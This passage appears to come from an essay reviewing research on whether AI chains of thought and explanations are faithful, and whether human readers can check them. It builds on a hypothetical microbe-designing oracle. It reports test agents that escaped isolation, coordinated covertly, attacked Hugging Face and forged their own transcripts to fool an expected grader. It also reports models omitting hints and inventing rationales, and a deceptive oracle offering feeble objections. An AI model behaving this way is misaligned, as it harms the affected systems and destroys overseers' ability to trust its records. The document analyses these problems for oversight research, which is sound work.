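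This is weaker evidence against relying on rationales than it seems, because many of the silent answers contained no rationale. The prompt asked the model to select one option, so a reply of just "B" followed the instructions. Young found that most silent answers were of this kind in the models that left the hint out most often. On a question about support for a free press, with the stolen-key hint, GPT-OSS-120B repeated the hint in its chain of thought and then answered only "B". A reader who gets one letter at least knows that they have no explanation. The 55.4% counts these answers together with the ones that offered reasons, so it doesn't measure how often a written rationale leaves out the hint behind the answer.

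The stated reasons are sometimes not the ones that produced the answer. On a medical question about diabetes, the chain of thought from DeepSeek-R1, one of the more open models in the study, included the point that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported option B. The model answered D, and its answer text justified D with the claim that diabetic patients have more dilute urine, which leaves fewer mineral deposits on a catheter. None of this had appeared in the chain of thought. The model had made up a mechanism for an answer it had chosen for some other reason, and a reader would need medical knowledge to doubt it.

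The word search misses paraphrases, as Young points out, but it can also count accidental matches. Its list includes ordinary words like "consistent", "source" and "sequence", which can easily turn up by chance in thousands of words of reasoning and are much less likely to in a short answer. For the earlier-answer hint, the search found a match in about 83% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 classified the chain of thought as relying on the hint in only 35.5%. Claude's standard was stricter, but accidental matches may explain part of the difference. Some answers also hit a length limit, which Young estimates could have shifted the overall figures by at most about three points.

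The differences between models are too large for any of this to explain. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer text in 19.6% of cases, and Step-3.5-Flash did so in 94.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the most faithful chains of thought in *Lie to Me*, left the hint out of its answer text in at least 92.5% of cases. A good faithfulness score for the chain of thought is therefore very weak evidence that the user gets a faithful rationale.

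Young guesses that the omissions come from training, because developers often reward these models for correct final answers with little regard for whether the chain of thought and the answer agree. A model can then learn to use whatever helps in its chain of thought and present a tidy answer, without planning to deceive anyone. In at least one case the omission was more deliberate, because GPT-OSS-120B wrote that it would avoid stating something outright so as not to cause confusion.

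### When the model has already decided

Reading the chain of thought is better than reading the answer alone, but the chain of thought may also have little to do with how the model chose its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to find when a model settles on its answer and compare that with when a reader could tell.

In one study, researchers cut off chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at many points and tried to predict the model's eventual answer at each point in three ways. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) and gives a probability for each of the four answer options. They also interrupted the model and made it answer at once. Finally, they showed the text so far to a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the writer had committed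 to an answer yet. If the probe can predict the answer long before a reader can, the text in between is at least partly for show.

On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, and the reading model caught up much later. On the harder GPQA questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and the reading model's rates of improvement, where zero means they improved at the same pace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, which suggests that some of that model's reasoning was for show even on hard questions.

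On an MMLU question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe assigned a probability of more than 90% to DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer before the model had written any reasoning. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction hardly changed. But on a question about Python, the model's reasoning at first pointed to an answer that was right for an older version of the language. Partway through, the model wrote that the question specified Python 3, and the answer favoured in its reasoning changed together with the probe's prediction.

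In this second example, the probe had reached 90% for the wrong answer before the model changed course, so a confident probe doesn't prove that the decision is final. Boppana and colleagues partly addressed this by singling out the chains of thought where the probe started at 90% or more and never fell below it. These made up 215 of the 522 MMLU chains they examined for DeepSeek-R1. Moments of reconsideration or sudden realisation were less than half as frequent per step in these chains as in the rest, so such moments usually seem to reflect real uncertainty.

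If a model settles on an answer before writing its chain of thought, the chain of thought is in effect a post-hoc explanation, even though it appears before the answer. It may still contain good reasons. Similarly, a doctor who recognises a rash at a glance and then goes through the textbook criteria is not lying, and the criteria are worth checking. But they would give a reader the wrong idea of how sure the doctor was, or which other diagnoses were ever serious possibilities.

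This is fairly encouraging for an oracle, because designing a new microbe is much more like solving a hard science problem than recalling a term. But the evidence comes from questions with four fixed options, and the microbes an oracle might design can't be reduced to four options.

### The case that explanations are informative anyway

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A language model computes many things at once, and any written explanation has to leave most of them out. If an explanation omits the hint only for brevity, asking the model for more explanations should eventually produce one that mentions it.

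Researchers drew 128 responses to each question from three small models to test whether repeated attempts would produce an explanation that mentioned the hint. When the hint was an answer suggested by a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor came close to 90% for one model but stayed below half for the other two. When the hint was in metadata, or black squares marked the suggested option, extra attempts made hardly any difference. In a further test, the researchers took chains of thought that never mentioned the hint and replaced them with three dots. In many settings more than a fifth of the answers changed, so the original text had affected some answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

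Their point about incompleteness is a good one, but the 90% is less comforting than it sounds. If a model mentioned the hint in 13% of its explanations on every question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 tries would be

1 − (1 − 0.13)^16 ≈ 0.89

and someone who asked once would still miss the hint 87% of the time. People who consult an oracle usually get one rationale. If it leaves out the deciding factor for the sake of brevity, they are no better informed than if it had left it out for a worse reason.

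*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection to hint tests, which is that models stop following planted hints as they improve, leaving the tests nothing to measure. The paper proposes testing whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. If the oracle's stated reason for choosing a microbe is its high fat content, you should be able to guess what it would choose if the fat content were lower.

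In their experiment a model reads, say, a description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its judgement. A second model, the predictor, sees all of this along with a similar patient who differs in one or two features, and has to guess what the first model will conclude about that patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If *b* is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *w* its accuracy with it, the score is

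*G* = (*w* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

which is the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If a predictor goes from 80% to 86%, it has gained 6 of the 20 points available, and *G* is 30%. A negative score means that the explanations did harm.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. The explanations made every model's answers easier to predict, with scores from 11% to 36.5%, or accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Models answer somewhat inconsistently, which limits how predictable they can be, but for the two models where the researchers calculated this limit, it was more than twice the model's score.

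To test whether any sensible explanation would help the predictor, whoever wrote it, the researchers swapped in explanations from models of other families that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations did better in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points on scores of 30% to 36%. So about nine-tenths of the benefit was available from a model that had no access to the first one's workings. Most of what the predictors learned may have been what any competent model would consider relevant to heart disease. The remainder is real but limited evidence that models have some information about their own decisions.

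Explanations also misled all five predictors at once in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.2, for example, had to decide whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive straight on, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers on each side were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would drive straight on again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Averaged over all the models, explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, with a score of 6%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes.

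Barez and colleagues draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the literature. They count an explanation as faithful only if it includes every causally important factor and its steps contribute to the answer, and they argue that current chains of thought often fail this test. One of their best examples does not involve a hint. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers examining its internals found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. Asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one, which is a correct way to add and would satisfy any reader who checked it.

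They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought, and found that 21.7% built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that a chain of thought reflects what the model computes. Among medical papers, 14 out of 35 did so.

The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought are useful for communication and monitoring, but object to relying on them without further checks. Mayne and colleagues say their measure is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. Some of the more pessimistic evidence is also old or limited, since the models Turpin tested are long out of date and the work on why explanations diverge from computation comes mostly from small models. The advice to verify a chain of thought against the model's internals is also hard to follow because, by Barez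 and colleagues' own account, the detailed methods scale poorly.

Someone deciding whether to build a particular microbe should still side with the pessimists. An explanation that improves predictions on average is useful, but the prediction test requires similar questions for which the oracle's answers are known, and it doesn't show whether the rationale for this microbe is misleading.

### Which faults a faithful rationale would reveal

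Even if the tests improved until people could be confident that a rationale names everything that led the oracle to its microbe, people would still have to recognise any honest error in it. Li and colleagues describe a model that claimed to have found a security hole in a program. It wrote that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would make the program reserve too little memory. This is impossible, because the functions that measure the text and those that copy it all stop at the same null character. Two human reviewers rejected the analysis, but a jury of three language models accepted it, even with the reference answer in front of them. Whether or not the analysis was faithful, it stated the error openly and the jury still missed it.

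A faithful rationale would also expose deliberate deception, because it would have to state the oracle's real aim, but an oracle that wanted to deceive people would not write one. A good record on earlier tests is limited reassurance here. Mayne and colleagues used questions on which the models had no obvious reason to misreport, and they say it is an open question how that setting relates to a hostile one. The stolen-key hint is a little closer to a hostile setting, because it gave the models something they might prefer not to mention. In 62.7% of those cases, words about the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer.

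Faithfulness helps least with the unrequested side effect, because a faithful rationale covers what caused the oracle to choose the microbe, and the danger is in what the microbe will do. If the oracle chose the microbe partly for its hardiness, a faithful rationale will include that, and an alert reader may think to ask about rivers. But if survival in water played no part in the choice, a faithful rationale can omit rivers, even if the oracle would have answered correctly had anyone asked about them.

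## What explanations do to the people who read them

An explanation can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or it can just make them agree with the AI more often. Both effects lead people to accept more right answers, so researchers distinguish them by including wrong answers too and counting how many of each kind people accept.

Suppose a share *q* of an AI's answers are right, and a reader accepts a share *r* of the right answers and a share *w* of the wrong ones. Overreliance is *w*:

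*w* = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

False trust has the same numerator but divides by the number of answers the reader accepted:

*F* = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted = (1 − *q*)*w* / (*qr* + (1 − *q*)*w*)

For the persuasive oracle, whose false trust was 50%, overreliance was 43%, or 30 of the 70 unsafe designs.

Explanations can persuade readers to accept many more wrong answers while barely changing false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a reader sees 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Without explanations, they accept 60 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 80 and 70. False trust rises only from 45% to 47%, but the reader accepts 20 more wrong answers. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by the difference between the shares they accept of each (*r* − *w*), stays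 at 10 percentage points. An explanation that informs people should increase that difference.

### Explanations that people can check

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in earlier experiments reporting benefits from explanations, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, even an explanation that didn't help them recognize the AI's mistakes.

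Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were favourable, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Everyone with an AI adviser saw its recommendation and confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

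On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations brought no significant gain on any of the three tasks. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations of wrong verdicts improved people's accuracy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on those reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to ignore the AI.

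Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, proposed that results like these occur because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. Their example is an AI that says whether a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, the reader has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI highlights a route, the reader can trace it in seconds and reject it if it crosses a wall. This check works even if the AI didn't find the route that way, so on this account faithfulness is largely irrelevant to the decision.

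Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five cases where it did, people with an AI adviser did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 they didn't, and in the remaining three they did equally well without the explanation. The split is a little too neat, and the results were already published when Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification. Still, the theory explains why highlighting the words that influenced a verdict achieves so little, since readers can't tell from those words whether the AI was right.

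A highlighted route proves that there is a way through a maze, but nothing that short can prove that there is no way through. "This microbe makes good bacon" is like claiming that a route exists, because someone can grow the microbe and fry the result. "This microbe does nothing else that you would object to" is like claiming that there is no route, and no rationale could let a reader verify it at a glance.

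People may also fail to check answers even when they have the means to. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that showed the claims in a language model's answers about scholarly papers next to the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. Some were short of time and edited the answers very little. With so few participants, the test could easily have missed a modest change in behaviour.

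Sources did better in a larger experiment. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with prepared answers presented as coming from an imaginary assistant. Some answers were right and some wrong, and each came with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones.

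People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but the evidence is limited because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. Readers may also lose this clue, since Wen and colleagues found fewer contradictions in a model's arguments after it was trained on human approval.

Kim and colleagues found that people who got an explanation or sources were more confident in their own answer and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. This is unfortunate because, if the oracle has information that its microbe thrives in rivers but has not mentioned it, a follow-up question is the reader's best chance of finding out.

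### Five groups judging the same AI

The experiments so far compared having an explanation with not having one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation. They wanted readers who knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to check the answer, so they recruited high-school graduates and showed them DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges.

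Each participant saw eight problems, four of which the model had answered correctly, and judged whether each answer was right. A correct judgement earned an extra 25 cents. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

- The answer-only group saw the problem and the model's answer.
- The rationale group also saw a case for the answer, which a different model had written on instructions to explain why the answer was correct.
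- The chain-of-thought group saw everything DeepSeek-R1 had written before answering.
- The summary group saw a version of that text in fewer than 250 words, written by another model.
- The for-and-against group saw reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust |
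|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusions that chains of thought and one-sided rationales are "persuasive but not informative" and that both significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. The answer-only group had the highest false trust, which the researchers acknowledge in a footnote and attribute to the readers' limited knowledge. The chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers, which is, if anything, what an informative explanation would do. The one-sided rationale fits their description a little better, because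 readers who saw it accepted more right and wrong answers, but the increase for wrong answers was only 3.8 points.

People shown the for-and-against format, the summary or the chain of thought accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group, though the chain of thought increased rejections of wrong answers by only 0.2 points. The paper is therefore also wrong to describe the for-and-against format as the only one that improved both.

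None of these differences is secure. Each acceptance rate in the table comes from about 100 judgements. If two groups of that size both tend to accept half of the wrong answers, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.07

or 7 points. The for-and-against group accepted 7.3 points fewer wrong answers than the answer-only group, and chance alone would produce a gap of 7 points or more nearly a third of the time. The extra right answers accepted by the rationale and chain-of-thought groups amount to about two standard errors, which is better but not by much. Even this is generous, because it treats eight judgements from one person as if they came from eight people.

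Combining the four groups that saw some kind of explanation gives slightly firmer evidence. They accepted about 71% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones, compared with 60% and 54% for the answer-only group. This looks more like help than persuasion. Kim and colleagues found the opposite for wrong answers in a larger, preregistered experiment, so their result deserves more weight as a general rule. The results may differ because the questions did. A reader can check a few steps of an algebra solution, as Fok and Weld would point out, but an explanation of a historical fact often just adds more facts to take on trust.

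The experiment's clearest result is that everyone did badly. The acceptance rates imply that readers judged between 53% and 61% of the answers correctly, when random guessing would have got 50%. Even with the best explanations, readers misjudged about two in five answers.

Wrong answers are also much rarer in practice than in this experiment. If 95% of the model's answers were right and the chain-of-thought group accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust would fall from 41.9% to

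(0.05 × 0.54) / (0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.54) ≈ 3.7%

though the readers would be no better at spotting mistakes. Low false trust may only mean that the AI is usually right. For an oracle that rarely proposes a dangerous microbe, overreliance is the more useful figure, because it shows how often people would go ahead when it did.

### Readers who know the subject

The experiment deliberately used readers who were not experts, and an expert might use the same explanation quite differently. Before participants saw the AI's answer, they said whether they could solve the problem themselves, and their responses are the closest thing to evidence on this point in the experiment.

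| Could the reader solve it? | Answer only | One-sided rationale | Chain of thought | Summary | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer at once | 80.0% | 76.9% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 61.5% |
| Might, given time | 47.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 64.0% |
| No | 46.7% | 51.2% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 56.7% |

The percentages are the shares of answers that readers judged correctly. Readers who thought they knew the answer did best with no explanation and worst with arguments for and against. Some of them may have abandoned a sound judgement after reading an explanation, but these subgroups are smaller than the main ones, and readers reported for themselves whether they knew the answer. Among readers who couldn't solve the problem, the chain of thought gave the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust, and the one-sided rationale helped least.

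A microbiologist judging the oracle's design would be somewhere in between. They would know far more than a layperson about what can go wrong with microbes, but nobody would already know the right answer for an organism that has never existed.

### Arguments for and against

The for-and-against format is attractive because it includes the case against an answer, which a one-sided rationale leaves out. Palod and colleagues compare it to a peer review that has to list a paper's strengths and weaknesses so that an editor can decide.

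Their printed example shows a weakness in how they carried it out. The problem was to evaluate an integral, and the model's answer, π²/4 − 2, was right. The case against it described mistakes that a solver could have made, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or getting a sign wrong and arriving at π²/4 + 2, but the model had made no mistake. A careful critic can raise objections like these against any answer, so they may make people more suspicious without helping them see which answers to suspect.

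Bansal and colleagues had tried something similar, showing some participants the case for the AI's second choice beside the case for its first. In a pilot study, this made people less inclined to follow the AI when it was wrong, but they also benefited less when it was right. The researchers then showed the case for the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with those low-confidence answers less often, but overall accuracy did not rise significantly, perhaps because doubting the AI's answer doesn't give people a better one.

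Suspicion is more useful to someone who consults an oracle about a microbe, because they can refuse to build it without having to come up with a better design. If an objection makes them reject a few good microbes along with a dangerous one, that may be acceptable.

An honest oracle asked for the case against its own design might also mention rivers, which it had no reason to bring up in a rationale about bacon. That would be a real objection, and a biologist could test it. But if the same system writes both sides, it chooses how strong the objections are. A deceptive oracle could offer three feeble ones and leave the reader thinking that they had heard the worst. (Debate between AIs tries to avoid this by giving the objections to an opponent.)

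### The formats that people like

Developers often judge explanations by asking users whether they found them helpful. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided rationales and 56.5% of the chains of thought. But one model solved the problems and another wrote the rationales, so people who read the rationales were not seeing the reasoning that had produced the answers.

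When participants found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they didn't. They also judged answers correctly less often (55.8% versus 66.7%). But participants judged each answer before rating its explanation, so some may have called the explanation helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested preferences more directly. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge in six formats, and kept only the problems it got right in all six. They inserted one error into some of the solutions. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, looked for errors and said which format they liked best.

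| Format | Preferred by | False alarms on sound solutions | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common answer from several chains | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then filled in | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

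The most popular format was a plan followed by a solution, but participants located little more than half of the errors with it. They found almost all of them with a plain chain of thought. Participants most often said that errors were easiest to locate in a series of smaller problems. They did locate errors well with that format, but they also reported the most errors that weren't there.

Lim and colleagues somewhat overstate the mismatch, since the plan beat the chain of thought by only 13 votes to 11. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, because each person judged each format only once in the error task. The rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would fit two and five false alarms out of 26. The gap in locating errors is much wider and harder to dismiss, though the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers could plant errors in only two of the formats for the general-knowledge questions.

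It is safer to conclude that a format's popularity doesn't show whether it exposes errors. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, so good results with a plain chain of thought here are weak evidence about one that runs to thousands of words.

### Which flaws readers miss

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared errors written into an AI's reasoning with steps missing from it. Each of 800 participants saw one case: a picture and description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. In most cases, the researchers had edited the reasoning to introduce a contradiction, an invented detail or an omission. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

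People reported an error in 69.0% of the cases with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and only 39.4% of those with an omission. They also reported one in 15.5% of the cases with sound reasoning. If that many people would object to anything, then the share who actually noticed the omission was about

1 − (1 − 0.394) / (1 − 0.155) ≈ 28%

compared with 63% for contradictions. Readers who missed a flaw trusted the system about as much as readers whose case had no flaw. The combination of a missed flaw and high agreement or trust was about twice as common for omissions as for the other two.

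The wording of the question may explain some of this. A reader who notices a missing step might not think of it as a "factual or logical error", or might assume that the step was too obvious to write down, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. But people in this experiment had an easier job than the reader of a rationale. They were asked to look for a flaw, and they could compare the reasoning with a picture of the situation, which someone reading about the bacon microbe can't do.

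People also checked less successfully when the explanation sounded certain. They reported errors 40.5% of the time when the reasoning used phrases like "without doubt", compared with 50.4% when it used words like "perhaps". Their stated trust hardly changed, so a survey about trust would have missed the effect.

AI readers also have difficulty noticing omissions. Six models given the same task caught between 30% and 68% of them, and generally did much better with contradictions. A prompt that asked specifically about missing steps raised detection of omissions to 90%, but it also produced false alarms on half of the sound cases. Omissions, which readers are worst at noticing, may also be the flaw they meet most often. They were the most common flaw in the six models' unedited reasoning, according to a count by GPT-5.2 that people partly checked.

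### Explanations written to mislead

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied explanations that argued for verdicts the researchers knew to be false. In most of the other experiments, nobody wanted the reader to believe a wrong answer. Even the one-sided rationales came from a model told to defend whatever answer it received.

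In one study, researchers had GPT-3, an early language model, explain news headlines and trivia statements by completing sentences such as "This is TRUE because...", for false statements as well as true ones. They selected explanations that read well and checked them by hand. Each of 1,192 participants rated 20 statements from definitely false to definitely true, saw the AI's verdict on each, and could then revise the rating. About half of the verdicts were deceptive. Some participants saw only the verdicts, while others also saw the explanations.

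Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines, and lowered belief in true ones, more than a false verdict without an explanation did. They also changed people's minds more than honest explanations did, possibly in part because a deceptive verdict more often contradicts what people already believe, which leaves more room for their beliefs to change. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking or distrusting AI did not necessarily protect people. Bad logic in the explanation did help, because people found an explanation less credible when its reasons did not support its verdict.

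One of the trivia examples printed in the paper has its labels reversed. The paper labels the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true, and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so if the experiment used this example as printed, people had good reason to find the "deceptive" explanation convincing. This error would not affect the results for headlines, because a separate group of participants rated those.

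*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that more than 200 participants reported nearly the same trust in wrong answers with misleading explanations as in right answers with honest ones. The paper also cites earlier work in which crafted explanations of older kinds of model misled experts.

Danry and colleagues tested a fairly mild form of deception, in which GPT-3 deceived on instruction. It had no aim of its own, no information about the particular reader, and no way to learn which explanations had worked. An oracle trying to get people to build its microbe might have all three. However, the researchers kept only the better explanations, so participants did not see the clumsy ones that an unaided model would also have produced.

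The defence that worked in this experiment would also help little against the rationale for the river microbe. Readers of a false verdict can notice that the reasons don't support it, but the fat content and yield do support the claim that the microbe makes good bacon. None of the experiments described here gave readers a right answer with an explanation that left out a harmful side effect.

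## Why people cannot check the full record

The full record for the bacon microbe would include the tests the oracle ran on each design, the rejected designs, and the search procedure. If the oracle detected that the microbe thrives in rivers, the record would include that too, but someone would still have to find it.

Suppose the oracle considers 100,000 designs and writes one page about each. At two minutes a page, a person working 40 hours a week would need about 83 weeks to read them all. A search of 100,000 designs is small by the standards of biology. If the oracle can put any of the four DNA letters at each of just 20 places in a genome, there are 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, possible designs. It can't write a page on each of those, so the reader also needs to know how it chose the 100,000.

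The search procedure may be the hardest part of the record to supply. Yudkowsky pointed out in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky that a route planner like Google Maps doesn't check every possible route. It uses shortcuts to find a good one quickly, and its suggestion depends partly on those shortcuts. Programmers can explain them because they wrote them, but a language model's shortcuts lie somewhere in its weights. A printout of the weights would be accurate, but no one could learn from it why the model never proposed a microbe that dies outside the factory.

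### Who keeps the log

An AI can write a log of its own work, or the machine it runs on can log the computation. If the AI writes the log, as in a chain of thought, people can read it, but the AI chooses what to include. If the machine keeps the log, the AI cannot choose the contents, but for a language model the contents are numbers. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and performs one multiplication with each of them for every token it writes. A 1,000-token answer then takes 100 trillion multiplications. Reading one per second would take about three million years and would only confirm that the arithmetic was correct.

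Translating the numbers into words doesn't make the full record understandable. Yampolskiy (2019) notes in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that people could in principle convert any neural network into a huge decision tree of "if" statements. They could read any one statement and still not understand the tree.

The software around the AI could keep a more practical log, recording each design the oracle sends to a simulator and each result that comes back. People can read such a log, and the oracle can't leave out a test by not mentioning it. But the log doesn't show why the oracle ran one test and not another, and it is only as trustworthy as the software that keeps it.

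### How long the reading takes

Yudkowsky's example of an unreadable explanation comes from Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Suppose Deep Blue calculates that you'll lose the game unless you move your pawn, and you want to know why. The complete answer is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves, each ending in a position that the program has scored. Reading one sequence per second without sleep, you would need almost 32 years for each billion. You would also have to decide whether you agreed with the scores.

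A sensible player would ask a smaller question, such as what happens if the pawn stays where it is. The answer might be that they lose a rook in four moves, and they can check that on a board. But the claim that moving the pawn is the *best* move depends on the whole search tree, because it covers every alternative. The claim "This microbe is the safest design" also covers every alternative.

Text written by a language model is much more compact than a chess tree, but there can be a lot of it. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute, a speed for reading a novel, would take 50 hours to read a million tokens, and somebody checking the biology would take longer.

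### An investigation with too much to read

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were not oracles, but they left the kind of record that people would want from one, including their chains of thought.

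Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the storage area where the agents left messages held about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million of those carried the agents' communications, mostly as fragments of files, and together they made up more than 70,000 messages and files. At a minute each, reading them all would take one person about 29 working weeks.

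The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, which were longer in total than the messages. Each transcript recorded one agent's reasoning and actions, and many ran to millions of tokens. If the average was only one million, one person would need 65,000 hours to read them all, or about 31 years of 40-hour weeks with no holidays. Three people reading for 12 hours on each of the six days would have read for 216 hours and covered about 0.3% of the transcripts. The real share must have been smaller, because the investigators also ran experiments and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

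So AI agents did most of the reading. The investigators read many of the messages and chunks of many transcripts. The AI agents had picked out most of those chunks, though the investigators also read some at random. The investigators ran twelve searches across the whole set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour. The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself a lot to read, and the investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of the searches. In a post about the work, Greenblatt said that they had done their best to check the most important claims by hand.

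They nearly missed important parts of what happened. For their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. These turned out to cover roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Someone who read every word of them would still have missed most of it, and could not have told from the transcripts that anything was missing.

The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The agents believed that an automatic grader would read the transcripts to check whether they had solved the exercises in the intended way, though OpenAI had not set one up. To get past the grader, they developed ways to make a transcript show output that the command in it had not produced. In one trial, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST".

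Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every case they saw was a small, obvious trial, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. A log kept by the surrounding software is therefore reliable only if the AI can't interfere with that software. The agents' motive is also worrying for the bacon case, because they tampered with the record when they expected somebody to judge them by it, and the oracle's full record is kept so that people can judge the oracle.

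### Steps that reading cannot check

More readers would help with length. A thousand people could get through 70,000 messages in 70 minutes if each message took a minute to read. But in Yudkowsky's cancer example, the oracle claims in one line of the record that a certain DNA sequence produces a protein that folds in a particular way, and no number of readers can tell by looking whether this is true. Someone could make the protein in a laboratory and examine it, but they would then be testing the answer, not reading the explanation.

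Dividing up the record can also hide a danger that appears only when someone puts two entries together. One person might read that the bacon microbe survives being dried out, and another that dust from the factory blows towards a river. Neither would be alarmed without seeing the other's entry. Among 70,000 entries there are about 2.4 billion pairs, and considering them all at one second per pair would take almost 78 years. A good index would rule out most pairs immediately, but someone has to know which subjects to index.

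The investigators also struggled to understand the agents' messages without the surrounding context, which was often elsewhere in the record. In one message, an agent asks another to look for a way to "bind forge" to something, and the investigators admit they don't know what this means.

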